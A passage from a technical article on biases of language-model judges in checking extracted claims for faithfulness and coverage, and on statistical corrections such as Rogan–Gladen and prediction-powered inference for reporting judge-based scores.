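A language model used as a judge may accept a claim because it matches something in its training data. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) calls this attestation bias and reports large effects in three families of language models. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares it with guessing from the hypothesis. The results look similar, but attestation bias comes from pretraining, so cleaner NLI data won't remove it.

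GPT-4o made this mistake in both directions of the check. It raised the faithfulness score by accepting the NASA claim, and it raised the coverage score by accepting the element about Google's most popular products, even though the coverage prompt forbade outside knowledge.

The effect is worse when the source is wrong. In the Flaherty case, a judge that relies on what it learned in training may reject the claim that faithfully repeats the biography's wrong date and accept the one that corrects it. It would then penalize the extractor that kept the error and reward the one whose correction prevented the fact-checker from seeing it.

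Do Rosario and Atef also told GPT-6 Astra to judge only from the evidence. Their prompt lists wrong numbers, dates and names, claims that are too broad, and unsupported causes as reasons to reject a claim. The model still accepted some unsupported claims, although their figures don't show how many of these involved outside knowledge. A more direct test for outside knowledge is to replace the names in both the evidence and the claim with invented ones. If a claim about "NASA's Curiosity rover" passes and the same claim about a made-up agency and rover fails, the model was relying on outside knowledge.

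*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* describes a related shortcut based on how common words are. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, so a model can predict that "sprint" entails "run" from frequency alone. In set C, "demolished" is rarer than "closed". A judge that follows this rule could treat the demolition claim as covering the closure, which would raise the set's element-level coverage from 25% to 50%.

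### Negation, numbers and quantifiers

Dropping "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence but leaves almost all its words in place. If the source were "The Harrow Street library did not close in 2009", a judge that relies on word overlap would accept "The Harrow Street library closed in 2009".

Training can also teach the opposite mistake, rejecting faithful claims. Of the 261 MultiNLI pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a pair has this pattern. Such a model would catch a claim that drops "not", but it would also reject the faithful claim "The library closed" when the source is "The council did not repair the roof, and the library closed".

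Negation in the hypothesis causes a similar problem. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction in a model that sees only the hypothesis. The model's average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction and 0.58 for entailment. A judge with this bias may reject the claim that a library never reopened, even when the source states it.

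Quantity cues usually bias a judge toward acceptance. Crowd workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by replacing an exact number with a looser one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) analyzes data in which "at least" occurs 386 times, with the entailment label in 93% of cases. A judge may therefore accept "The Harrow Street library was open for at least fifteen years", although the library was open only from 1998 to 2009, about eleven years.

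Vague numbers can also raise coverage. "The Harrow Street library opened in the 1990s" doesn't entail that it opened in 1998, but the texts are similar enough that a judge might wrongly mark the date as entailed. Most of this evidence concerns training data for classifiers, so it shows which alterations to test but not how often a current language model misjudges them.

### Lost attribution, conditions and doubt

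HANS also includes sentences in which one clause affects whether another can be taken as true. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" entails neither that the doctor resigned nor that the lawyer danced. BERT rejected the if-clause as a claim in 49% of such pairs, but never rejected the main clause. An extractor makes the same mistake when it drops the condition on the library's reopening and states the reopening as fact.

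Whether a sentence entails a claim it attributes to someone depends on the verb, and a judge has to learn this for each verb. "An engineer said that the roof had leaked for years" doesn't entail that it had, because the engineer could be wrong. "The engineer knew that the roof had leaked for years" does entail it, and HANS labels such pairs as entailment.

Metropolitansky and Larson found that one of GPT-4o's element lists stated plainly that light always travels at a constant speed, where the source described Einstein's recognition that it does. They count this as an error because it turns one person's view into a general fact. This is debatable, because "recognition", like "knew", normally implies that what is recognized is true. It would clearly be an error if the source said "Einstein's belief". GPT-4o was listing elements here, not judging claims, but the plain statement can still affect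 coverage, because a strict judge may decide that a claim beginning "Einstein recognized that" doesn't cover it.

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, as a judge, also leans toward "entailment" when either text contains a word of doubt such as "might". This bias would make the claim "The roof leaked" more likely to pass when the source is "The roof may have leaked".

When an entailment model overlooks attribution, it raises the faithfulness score by accepting a claim that drops "an engineer said" from the source, and it raises the coverage score by counting the source sentence as covered even though no claim mentions the engineer.

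### Combining facts from several sentences

The judge has to combine sentences to check nearly every decontextualised claim. For example, a library's name may come from one sentence and its closing date from the next.

GPT-4o sometimes failed to consider the context around a source sentence. One answer in Metropolitansky and Larson's data explained that many Spaniards had long considered flamenco vulgar, and later that it gradually became a symbol of national identity. The extracted claim combined these points, and GPT-4o rejected it because the source sentence alone didn't contain all the details. This kind of mistake lowers the faithfulness score and is likely to affect extractors that add the most context.

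The same model also combined facts too freely when it judged coverage, as in the dopamine and gene therapy examples. Since nearly all its coverage mistakes were too generous, its mistakes in combining facts probably raise coverage overall. A classifier that can't connect separate claims at all would fail even set B and lower coverage.

### Length and order of the joint premise

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 also leans toward "entailment" when the hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise. Most coverage checks meet this condition because each claim in the joint premise repeats the name of its subject. For example, Set A has 22 words and the library sentence has 12. The difference is much larger when the premise joins the claims from a whole passage. Faithfulness checks also meet this condition whenever the premise includes context.

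The bias therefore tends to raise both scores. A long hypothesis can instead lower them, such as when an evaluator checks a whole answer at once, because classifiers trained on SNLI have learned to associate long hypotheses with "neutral". *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models generally did worse on NLI pairs with metaphors when the sentences were longer and shared fewer words, but this result measures accuracy, not the direction of the mistakes.

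The order of claims mostly affects coverage. Coverage rises if a judge infers a cause from the order of set A's claims, or if it fails to detect that the order of events was lost, as GPT-4o-mini often did with the shuffled stories.

### Several cues at once

A real claim can trigger more than one of these biases. Sun and colleagues built 6,000 pairs in which five cues all favor "entailment": a short hypothesis, shared words, similar meaning, a word such as "might", and the pronoun "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. Another 6,000 pairs have three of the five cues. All three labels are equally common, so random guessing would score 33%.

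| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Reasoning helps GPT-5.1 a lot with three cues but barely with five. Sun and colleagues conclude that the combined biases still mislead even the strongest models.

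The five-cue result is weaker evidence than it looks. In every neutral pair, the premise describes someone whose name could be a man's or a woman's, and the hypothesis calls that person "he". Sun and colleagues label these pairs neutral because the premise doesn't give the person's sex. Many readers would take "he" to mean the person just mentioned and accept the hypothesis. A model that did this and made no other mistakes would score 67%, only slightly above Claude. More reasoning wouldn't necessarily change how such a model reads the pronoun.

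### When careful people disagree

Some pairs have no single correct label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, 2019) asked 50 people to rate each of 500 pairs from five datasets on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

They then tested whether the ratings for each pair formed one group or several, and confirmed the result on held-out ratings. Most pairs had one group, but 20% had a substantial second one. People disagreed, for instance, about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and about whether "confesses that" implies that the thing confessed happened. "The leaking roof forced the library to close" would be a similar case for the library sentence. Some readers will think "because" supports "forced", and others will want evidence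 that the council had no choice.

More context didn't settle such disagreements. In a separate experiment, the average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as exploratory, partly because longer texts are more tiring to rate.

A judge's probability doesn't identify the pairs people disagree about either. BERT was confident about some pairs that divided people and undecided about others where people agreed. A probability of 0.55 therefore doesn't mean that 55% of readers would accept the claim.

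Disagreement among annotators also makes judges harder to evaluate. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski converted the ratings they had collected to labels, the majority label matched the original for 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of the MultiNLI pairs. Some of GPT-5.1's apparent mistakes on MultiNLI may therefore be reasonable answers.

This doesn't justify the models' failures on HANS. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, but three linguists averaged 97%, so careful readers largely agree. The crowd workers also did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, while the models got almost all the non-entailed ones wrong.

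To separate the two problems, an evaluator can have several people label each test claim independently and count a judge's verdict as wrong only when it contradicts a label they agree on. The evaluator can then use the disputed claims to report faithfulness as a range. If people agree that 90 of 100 claims are faithful and 4 are distorted, but disagree on the other 6, faithfulness is between 90% and 96%, and no judge can narrow that range.

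### Direction of each bias

| Mistake | Faithfulness | Coverage | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a hypothesis that shares the premise's words | Raises | Raises | BERT; less often in Qwen3 235B and GPT-5.1 |
| Rejecting a paraphrase | Lowers | Lowers | GPT-5.1 |
| Accepting short or vague wording | Raises | Raises for short elements | Classifiers trained on SNLI or MultiNLI |
| Rejecting a long hypothesis or one with "because" | Lowers for long claims | Lowers | Classifiers trained on SNLI or MultiNLI |
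| Using outside knowledge | Raises; lowers if the source is wrong | Raises; lowers if the source is wrong | GPT-4o, for true additions |
| Overlooking a dropped "not" | Raises | Raises | Expected from word overlap |
| Treating any negation as contradiction | Lowers | Lowers | Cue in NLI training data |
| Accepting a wrong or looser number | Raises | Raises | Cue in NLI training data |
| Overlooking lost attribution, conditions or doubt | Raises | Raises | BERT for conditions; GPT-5.1 for doubt |
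| Failing to combine sentences | Lowers | Lowers | GPT-4o, for faithfulness |
| Combining facts that don't belong together | Raises | Raises | GPT-4o, for coverage |
| Accepting more when the premise is much longer | Raises | Raises | GPT-5.1 |
| Inferring a cause from the order of claims | No effect on single claims | Raises | Expected from how readers interpret order |

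## Calculating and correcting the bias in a reported score

How far a judge's mistakes move a score depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the share of claims that are really faithful. Let *p* be that true share, *q* the share the judge accepts, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge accepts a share Se of the faithful claims and wrongly accepts a share 1 − Sp of the distorted ones, so on average

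$$q = \text{Se}\,p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$$

Suppose 900 of an extractor's 1,000 claims are faithful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The judge accepts 855 of the 900 faithful claims and 30 of the 100 distorted ones, so the extractor scores 0.885 instead of 0.90.

### Why gaps between extractors shrink

Rearranging the formula gives

$$q = (1-\text{Sp}) + (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\,p$$

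This is a straight line in *p* with slope Se + Sp − 1, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. Here *J* is 0.65, so each extra point of true faithfulness adds only 0.65 points to the score.

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.885 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0.30 |

Two extractors with true rates of 0.90 and 0.80 get reported scores of 0.885 and 0.82, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the two kinds of mistake cancel, (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 0.857 for this judge. Reported scores are too low for extractors above that rate and too high for those below it.

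Shrinkage alone never changes which of two extractors scores higher. But it makes a real difference between them harder to detect, and collecting more verdicts from the same judge will not restore the missing 3.5 points.

### How the better extractor can rank second

The order of the extractors is guaranteed to be correct only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both extractors' claims. If the better extractor adds a lot of context to its claims and the judge often misses the support for that context, the judge's sensitivity might fall to 0.85 for this extractor alone. The observed rate would then be 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.795, below the worse extractor's 0.82.

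Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real reversal of this kind. Two small language models answered multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 12B got 76.6% right and Qwen 2.5 7B got 71.8%. A third model, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct choice. It accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's, mainly because its sensitivity differed between the two models. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

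A significance test on the judge's verdicts does not protect against the judge's bias. If two extractors are both 90% faithful, but the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for one and 0.94 for the other, then with 20,000 claims from each, the spurious gap of 0.9 points is significant at *p* ≈ 0.006. In simulations, Arawjo (2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*) found that for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding is highest when the judge agrees almost perfectly with people. This is likely because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias can produce a significant result.

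This affects how to interpret Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison of four extractors. GPT-4o accepted 99.0% of Claimify's claims and 96.6% of SAFE's (*p* < 0.001). If GPT-4o's sensitivity were about 2.4 points lower for SAFE, the two could be equally faithful. That is quite possible, because SAFE draws on the whole answer and GPT-4o sometimes rejects claims that combine distant parts of the context. DnD's deficit of about 10 points is much harder to explain by a difference in sensitivity.

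### The same claims under two classifiers

Published precision and recall are enough to estimate how much the choice of judge matters. On a test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported examples, a judge with precision *P* and recall *R* has a specificity of

$$\text{Sp} = 1 - R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

because every accepted supported example comes with (1 − *P*)/*P* accepted unsupported ones. Applied to two of the classifiers that Huang tested, this gives:

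| Classifier | Precision | Sensitivity (recall) | Specificity | Observed rate when the true rate is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bart-large-mnli | 0.8293 | 0.9948 | 0.795 | 0.916 |
| nli-roberta-base | 0.9721 | 0.9032 | 0.974 | 0.815 |

The same claim set would score 10 points higher with one classifier than with the other. The score from nli-roberta-base is further from the truth, even though that classifier has the better overall accuracy. It rejects one faithful claim in ten, and because most of the claims are faithful, these errors bias the score more than the other classifier's errors in accepting unfaithful claims.

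The calculation assumes that the error rates from Huang's test hold for another extractor's claims, which may not be true. The unsupported examples in that test were easy to reject, so the measured specificities probably overstate how often the classifiers would reject real distortions. Huang built separate examples for faithfulness, coverage and overlap between claims but reports a single precision and recall for each classifier, so the rates may be averages over three different tasks.

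### Coverage errors compound

For coverage, the same formula applies to individual elements, with *p* as the share of elements that the claims really convey. The element-level error rates cannot be reused to correct a sentence-level score in which a sentence passes only if the judge accepts every element.

Suppose a sentence has five elements, and the judge has the same rates as before and makes independent mistakes. If the claims convey all five elements, the sentence passes 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. If one element is missing, the sentence passes only when the judge accepts the other four and wrongly accepts the missing one, which happens 0.95⁴ × 0.30 = 24% of the time. An extractor that fully covers 80% of such sentences and misses one element in each of the rest would score about 67%.

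Longer sentences do worse for no fault of the extractor. With ten elements, a fully covered sentence passes only 60% of the time.

However, mistakes within a sentence are rarely independent. In Metropolitansky and Larson's hand check of coverage labels, 24 of 25 mistakes were in the same direction, and many had a common cause. In the extreme case, the judge is lenient on some sentences and strict on others, so whenever it accepts a missing element, it also accepts everything else in the sentence.

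| Sentence with five elements | Passes if mistakes are independent | Passes in the extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| All covered | 77% | 95% |
| One missing | 24% | 30% |
| Two missing | 8% | 30% |

Correlated mistakes therefore cause fewer complete claim sets to fail, but they also cause badly incomplete ones to pass far more often. An evaluator who reports a pass rate for sentences should measure sensitivity and specificity on whole sentences, rather than derive them from the rates for elements.

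Averaging over elements avoids the compounding. A fully covered sentence then scores 0.95 on average, and a sentence with one missing element averages 0.82 instead of the correct 0.80. Correlation between mistakes doesn't change these averages, but it does increase the uncertainty. If the correlation between mistakes in the same sentence is 0.3, checking 500 elements from 100 sentences estimates the judge's error rate only about as precisely as checking 227 unrelated elements.

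### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for *p* recovers the true rate from the observed one:

$$\hat p = \frac{q + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It gives (0.885 + 0.70 − 1)/0.65 = 0.90 for the extractor that scored 0.885, and 0.80 for the one that scored 0.82.

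In practice the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which consists of claims with both a human label and a verdict from the judge. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\dfrac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \hat p^2\,\dfrac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}$$

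where *n* is the number of claims judged, *m*₁ the number of faithful claims in the calibration set and *m*₀ the number of distorted ones. With 1,000 claims judged and 100 calibration claims of each kind, the 95% interval around 0.90 is ±6.8 points, or about 83% to 97%. Three-quarters of the variance comes from the estimate of sensitivity, because most of the claims are faithful. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate and make a similar adjustment to *q*, which changes the interval to about 84% to 99%.

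That formula treats claims as independent, which they usually aren't when several come from the same text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* deals with this by resampling whole documents. In that 2026 paper, GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. On 164 labeled pairs it had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. To get an interval, the researchers repeated these steps 10,000 times:

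1. Draw 82 scientific papers at random, with replacement, and calculate the observed rate from their pairs.
2. Draw a new sensitivity and specificity at random, to reflect the size of the calibration set.
3. Apply the correction.

The interval is the middle 95% of the results. For extracted claims, the evaluator would draw whole source texts in step 1. According to the paper, the method assumes that error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs.

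Correcting a score with error rates measured on another extractor's claims can increase its bias. In the invented example where the ranking reverses, the better extractor scored 0.795 because the judge's sensitivity was 0.85 for its claims. Correcting with that sensitivity gives the true score, 0.90. Correcting with 0.95, the sensitivity measured on the other extractor's claims, gives 0.76 and widens the other extractor's false lead from 2.5 points to 3.8. In Fiedler's biology case, correcting Gemma's score with error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened Qwen's false lead from 12.7 points to 33.0.

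Checking that the error rates look similar does not ensure that a shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically significant difference in Mistral's *J* between the two models, whose true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. After the shared correction, Gemma still appeared 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### When the correction breaks down

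If Se + Sp is 1, the judge accepts the same share of faithful and distorted claims. Its verdicts then contain no information about faithfulness, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 1, the division magnifies every error. With a *J* of 0.05, a one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. Mistral's *J* for Gemma's biology answers was 0.094, and when Fiedler used Gemma's own calibration data, the interval for its accuracy ran from 0% to 100%.

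A small calibration set can produce much the same failure. In Metropolitansky and Larson's check of 80 claims, GPT-4o probably caught about one distortion and missed three, which puts specificity at 0.25, sensitivity at 0.97 and *J* at 0.22. The correction would turn Claimify's 99.0% into an impossible 107%, and DnD's 89.1% into 63%. If the sample had included one more distortion that GPT-4o also caught, DnD's corrected score would be 78%.

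Lee and colleagues' code sets results above 1 to 1 and results below 0 to 0. A corrected score of exactly 100% is therefore a reason to check the calibration data and doesn't show that the extractor is perfect.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator labels a random sample of *m* claims, measures how far the judge's score on that sample differs from the human score, and subtracts the difference from the judge's score on all the other claims:

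$$\hat p = q - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\text{judge}_j - \text{human}_j)$$

Each verdict or label is scored 1 for "entailed" and 0 otherwise. In the 80-claim check, GPT-4o wrongly accepted three claims and wrongly rejected two, a net error of one extra acceptance, which raises its score on the sample by 1.25 percentage points. PPI subtracts this bias from GPT-4o's average score over the four extractors, lowering it from 96.0% to 94.7%, with a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points. With only 20 labeled claims per extractor, separate corrections would be too uncertain to help rank the extractors.

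The method also works for scores that are not yes-or-no, such as a sentence's element-level coverage. For each sampled sentence, the evaluator subtracts a person's score from the judge's, then subtracts the average of these differences from the reported score. Correlated mistakes within a sentence need no special treatment, because each sentence contributes only one difference.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

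$$\hat p = \text{human}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\text{judge}_{\text{rest}} - \text{judge}_{\text{sample}})$$

Each of the three terms is an average score on either the labeled sample or the remaining claims. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the average of the human labels. The method picks the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

For the invented extractor with a true rate of 0.90, suppose that people label 200 claims at random and the judge alone scores another 10,000. The expected 95% intervals are:

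| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| PPI | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.3 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than using the human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 93% on both for the correction to do better at this true rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that if the labeled cases are a random sample, PPI has a smaller variance in large samples than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance.

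They also tried the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, using 10% of the choices for calibration. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, the 90% intervals for a win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labeled choices, and averaging those alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide. Using the judges' verdicts apparently did not narrow the interval, which is not surprising because their *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46.

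As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that PPI is worthwhile when the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's is at least about 0.4, and that the judge is too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The invented judge's squared correlation is 0.37, just short of worthwhile, even though it judges 92.5% of these claims correctly. Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

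### Why Rogan–Gladen still has a use

PPI needs a calibration sample with the same mix of faithful and distorted claims as the claims it corrects. Suppose half the claims in the calibration set are distorted instead. The judge accepts 62.5% of that set, 12.5 points too many. Subtracting 12.5 points from 0.885 gives 0.76, far below the true 0.90. Rogan–Gladen gives 0.90 with the same data because it uses sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on the mix.

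This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for the older method, and it matters to anyone who creates distortions by altering dates and names. But the correction then assumes that the judge treats artificial distortions like real ones. If the judge's specificity is 0.95 on altered dates and 0.70 on extractors' real errors, the corrected rate is 0.93, which is further from the true 0.90 than the uncorrected score.

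Correction doesn't always improve a ranking either. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate over 100 random splits of the data. With verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash, correction raised the share of splits that gave the correct order from 0% to 37%. With verdicts from GPT-4.1, it lowered the share from 86% to 46%. When 40% of the data was used for calibration instead of 10%, correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

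For most extraction tests, PPI++ with a random sample from each extractor is the better choice, but it can still be wrong. In Fiedler's biology case, it put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals missed the true difference.

### Choosing which claims to label

A random sample gives a poor estimate of the judge's specificity when distortions are rare. If 1% of claims are distorted, a sample of 80 has a 45% chance of including none. A sample of 200 will include about two, and if the judge flags both, its specificity could still be anywhere from 16% to 100%. Estimating a specificity of 70% to within 10 points takes about 80 distorted claims, so a random sample would need about 8,000 labeled claims.

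Uncertainty about the judge's specificity can matter even though specificity affects few claims. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.99 accepts 98.5% of an extractor's claims. The corrected faithfulness is 99.5% if specificity is 1 and 97.4% if it is 0.2. These scores differ by only two points, but the second means the extractor distorts about five times as many claims.

A more efficient way is to sample by verdict. If the invented judge scores 10,000 claims, it accepts 8,850 and rejects 1,150. The evaluator could label one in 50 of the accepted claims and one in ten of the rejected ones, with these expected results:

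| Judge's verdict | Labeled | Faithful | Distorted | Each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 177 | 171 | 6 | 50 claims |
| Rejected | 115 | 45 | 70 | 10 claims |

The sample contains 76 distorted claims, where a random sample of the same size would have about 29. Multiplying each row of the table by its weight corrects for this, and gives a sensitivity of 8,550/9,000 = 0.95 and a specificity of 700/1,000 = 0.70. The unweighted counts would give incorrect values of 171/216 = 0.79 and 70/76 = 0.92. The weighted counts also provide an estimate of the true rate of faithful claims, 9,000 out of 10,000.

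*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses a similar design, with human checks spread evenly over the judge's different scores and those scores hidden from the experts. According to the paper, the resulting agreement figures describe the checked sample, not the judge's average reliability on the whole benchmark.

The weakness of sampling by verdict is that the specificity estimate depends on only six distorted claims among those the judge accepted, which represent 300. To find more distorted claims, the evaluator can divide the accepted claims into further groups and label a larger share of the suspicious ones, such as those that a judge from another model family rejects or that contain a name missing from the source. The evaluator must still label some claims in every group and weight each label by its group.

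When the evaluator can choose how many faithful and distorted claims to include in a Rogan–Gladen calibration set, Lee and colleagues recommend first labeling about ten of each to get rough error rates, then choosing the split that gives the narrowest interval. This split is usually uneven. For the invented judge and 200 labels, their formula gives 48 distorted claims and 152 faithful ones.

Coverage needs its own sample of sentences, and the evaluator should fix the sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work applying PPI to AI evaluation assumes that earlier answers don't influence which cases people label next. An evaluator who keeps adding labels wherever the judge has just made a mistake breaks this assumption and needs one of the newer methods designed for adaptive labeling.

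### What to report

Fiedler proposes a checklist for scores that come from a language-model judge. Adapted to claim extraction, a report should state:

- **The scores.** Give the judge's raw score and the corrected one, and name the correction.
- **The unit.** Say whether the average runs over claims, elements, sentences or texts, and whether one failed element fails a sentence.
- **The judge.** Give the exact model version, the prompt or threshold, and how much context the premise contains.
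- **The labels.** Say how many claims or sentences people labeled for each extractor, how the evaluator chose them, whether the labelers could see the judge's verdicts, and how often they disagreed.
- **The error rates.** Give sensitivity and specificity with their counts and intervals, separately for faithfulness and coverage.
- **The interval.** Say whether it includes uncertainty from the labels, the choice of texts and repeated runs of the judge.
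- **Comparisons.** Give an interval for the difference between two extractors, calculated on the same texts, and say whether each extractor had its own calibration labels. If the error rates differ, or *J* is low, make a weaker claim.

For the invented extractor, the entry for faithfulness might read: "The judge accepted 88.5% of 10,000 claims. Two people labeled another 200 randomly chosen claims from the same extractor without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge accepted 171 of the 180 faithful claims (95%, interval 91% to 97%) and rejected 14 of the 20 distorted ones (70%, interval 48% to 85%). Faithfulness corrected by PPI++ is 90.0% (interval 86.7% to 93.3%)."
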